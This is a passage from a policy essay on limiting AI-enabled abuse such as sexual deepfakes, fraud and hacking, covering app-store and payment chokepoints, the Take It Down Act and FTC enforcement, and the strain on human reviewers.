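Restricting one generator leaves the others available, so campaigners also press the companies whose services abusers use to find tools, pay for them and share the results. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology involved in sexual deepfakes, including search engines, advertising, app stores and payment processors. It cites a count of 55 nudify apps on Google's app store and 47 on Apple's. Only those two companies would need to act to remove the apps, and doing so might stop many teenagers from coming across one. The same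 services can still operate as websites, where payment companies may have more influence.

Closing a major website is more drastic. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its services. A week earlier, the US House had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other forums over the following months, using trends in other kinds of pornography on each forum to predict deepfake activity. One forum had 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and a 4chan board used mainly to request deepfakes had about 3,300 more.

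The researchers conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved the activity elsewhere. But MrDeepfakes averaged only about 134 posts a week over its seven years, so unless it was much busier near the end, its former users can't explain such large increases. AI image tools were also improving, which would increase deepfakes without affecting the other pornography used for comparison. The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on these forums kept growing, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without the closure. It also ends in September 2025, more than seven months before the Act's rules for platforms took effect.

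Large platforms can remove images quickly when they have a reason to. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers reported nude images on X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual within three weeks, but copyright complaints about such images led to quick removals. The Take It Down Act gives victims of sexual abuse a similar legal way to get images removed. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) explains.

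The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its guidance for businesses (FTC, 2026). When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them. It also sent warning letters to 12 nudify websites, though it said these were not formal findings that the recipients had broken the law. In September the FTC published further advice for victims in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC seems to have filed no widely reported lawsuit under these rules by then, so it is too early to judge whether the penalties deter anyone.

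A removal rule applies to images from any tool, including open-weight models. But the victim has to discover the image first, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove it. At the rate counted in early January, Grok would have produced over 320,000 more images in that time. When a single hosted model produces abusive images on that scale, refusing the requests protects far more people than removing the images one by one.

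### Comparing the chokepoints

| Step | Does the abuse need it? | Suppliers | Can they identify abusers? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: entry | Yes | Each organisation guards its own network | Sometimes, from unusual logins or activity | Another flaw or a stolen password |
| Hacking: ransom payment | For extortion, but not spying | Victims, insurers and cryptocurrency exchanges | The victim knows, but others may not | Selling stolen data |
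| Fraud: bank transfer | Often | 19 firms handle 95% of Britain's fast transfers | Often, from the payment and the receiving account | Foreign transfers and cryptocurrency |
| Deepfakes: generator | Yes | Dozens of apps, plus open-weight models | Yes, if the model is hosted | Many |
| Deepfakes: app store | No | Two main companies | They can identify the apps, but not each abuser | Websites |
| Deepfakes: platform | For public humiliation, but not private use | A few large sites and many small ones | Usually after a report | Forums and private chats |

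Bank transfers are the most promising of these chokepoints, for much the same reasons as DNA orders. In both cases, a few firms handle most of the transactions, and each firm can see something useful about the customer. Hacking has no similar chokepoint, because every organisation has to guard its own network and the weakest ones will remain exposed. For deepfakes, the best place to act depends on how determined the abuser is. Restricting popular generators and app stores mainly stops casual abusers, while platforms can limit the harm that determined ones do.

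### When attacks are automatic and reviewers are human

Many of these defences depend on a person making a decision. A security worker reads an alert, a bank employee phones a customer, or a moderator looks at a photo. AI lets attackers produce more cases without making the reviewers any faster.

Suppose a bank has 20 employees who can each call 25 customers a day to check suspicious payments, or 500 in total. They can keep up with 400 suspicious payments a day. If scammers use AI to approach more people and the number rises to 1,000, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After ten days, the bank is holding 5,000 payments, which would take its staff another ten days to clear even if no more arrived. It must then release payments unchecked, keep honest customers waiting or hire more people. Open-source maintainers face the same problem with reports of software flaws.

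AI can do some of the sorting. Fontana and colleagues used an open-weight model to screen their 50,000 conversations, and it flagged 2,643 for a person to check, which cut the human work by about 95%. The person confirmed 1,526 of them. If X had automatically punished everyone the model flagged, more than four in ten of its decisions would have been wrong by the researchers' standard. The researchers had one person do all the checking to limit how many people saw disturbing images. Even with faster software, human reviewers would still have to see such images.

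A platform with 48 hours to answer each removal request has a strong reason to delete the content before investigating. Someone could use a model to write thousands of convincing false requests against a journalist or a rival, and real victims would then have to wait in the same queue.

Defences hold up better when they don't need a person to decide each case. A login system that requires a physical key can reject a million guesses as easily as one, and a bank can automatically delay a customer's first large payment to a new account. These rules sometimes block or delay honest people, such as an employee who has lost a key or a buyer about to miss the deadline on a house. Staff must be able to make exceptions, but scammers will try to get them too, so checking these requests is where organisations most need experienced people with enough time.
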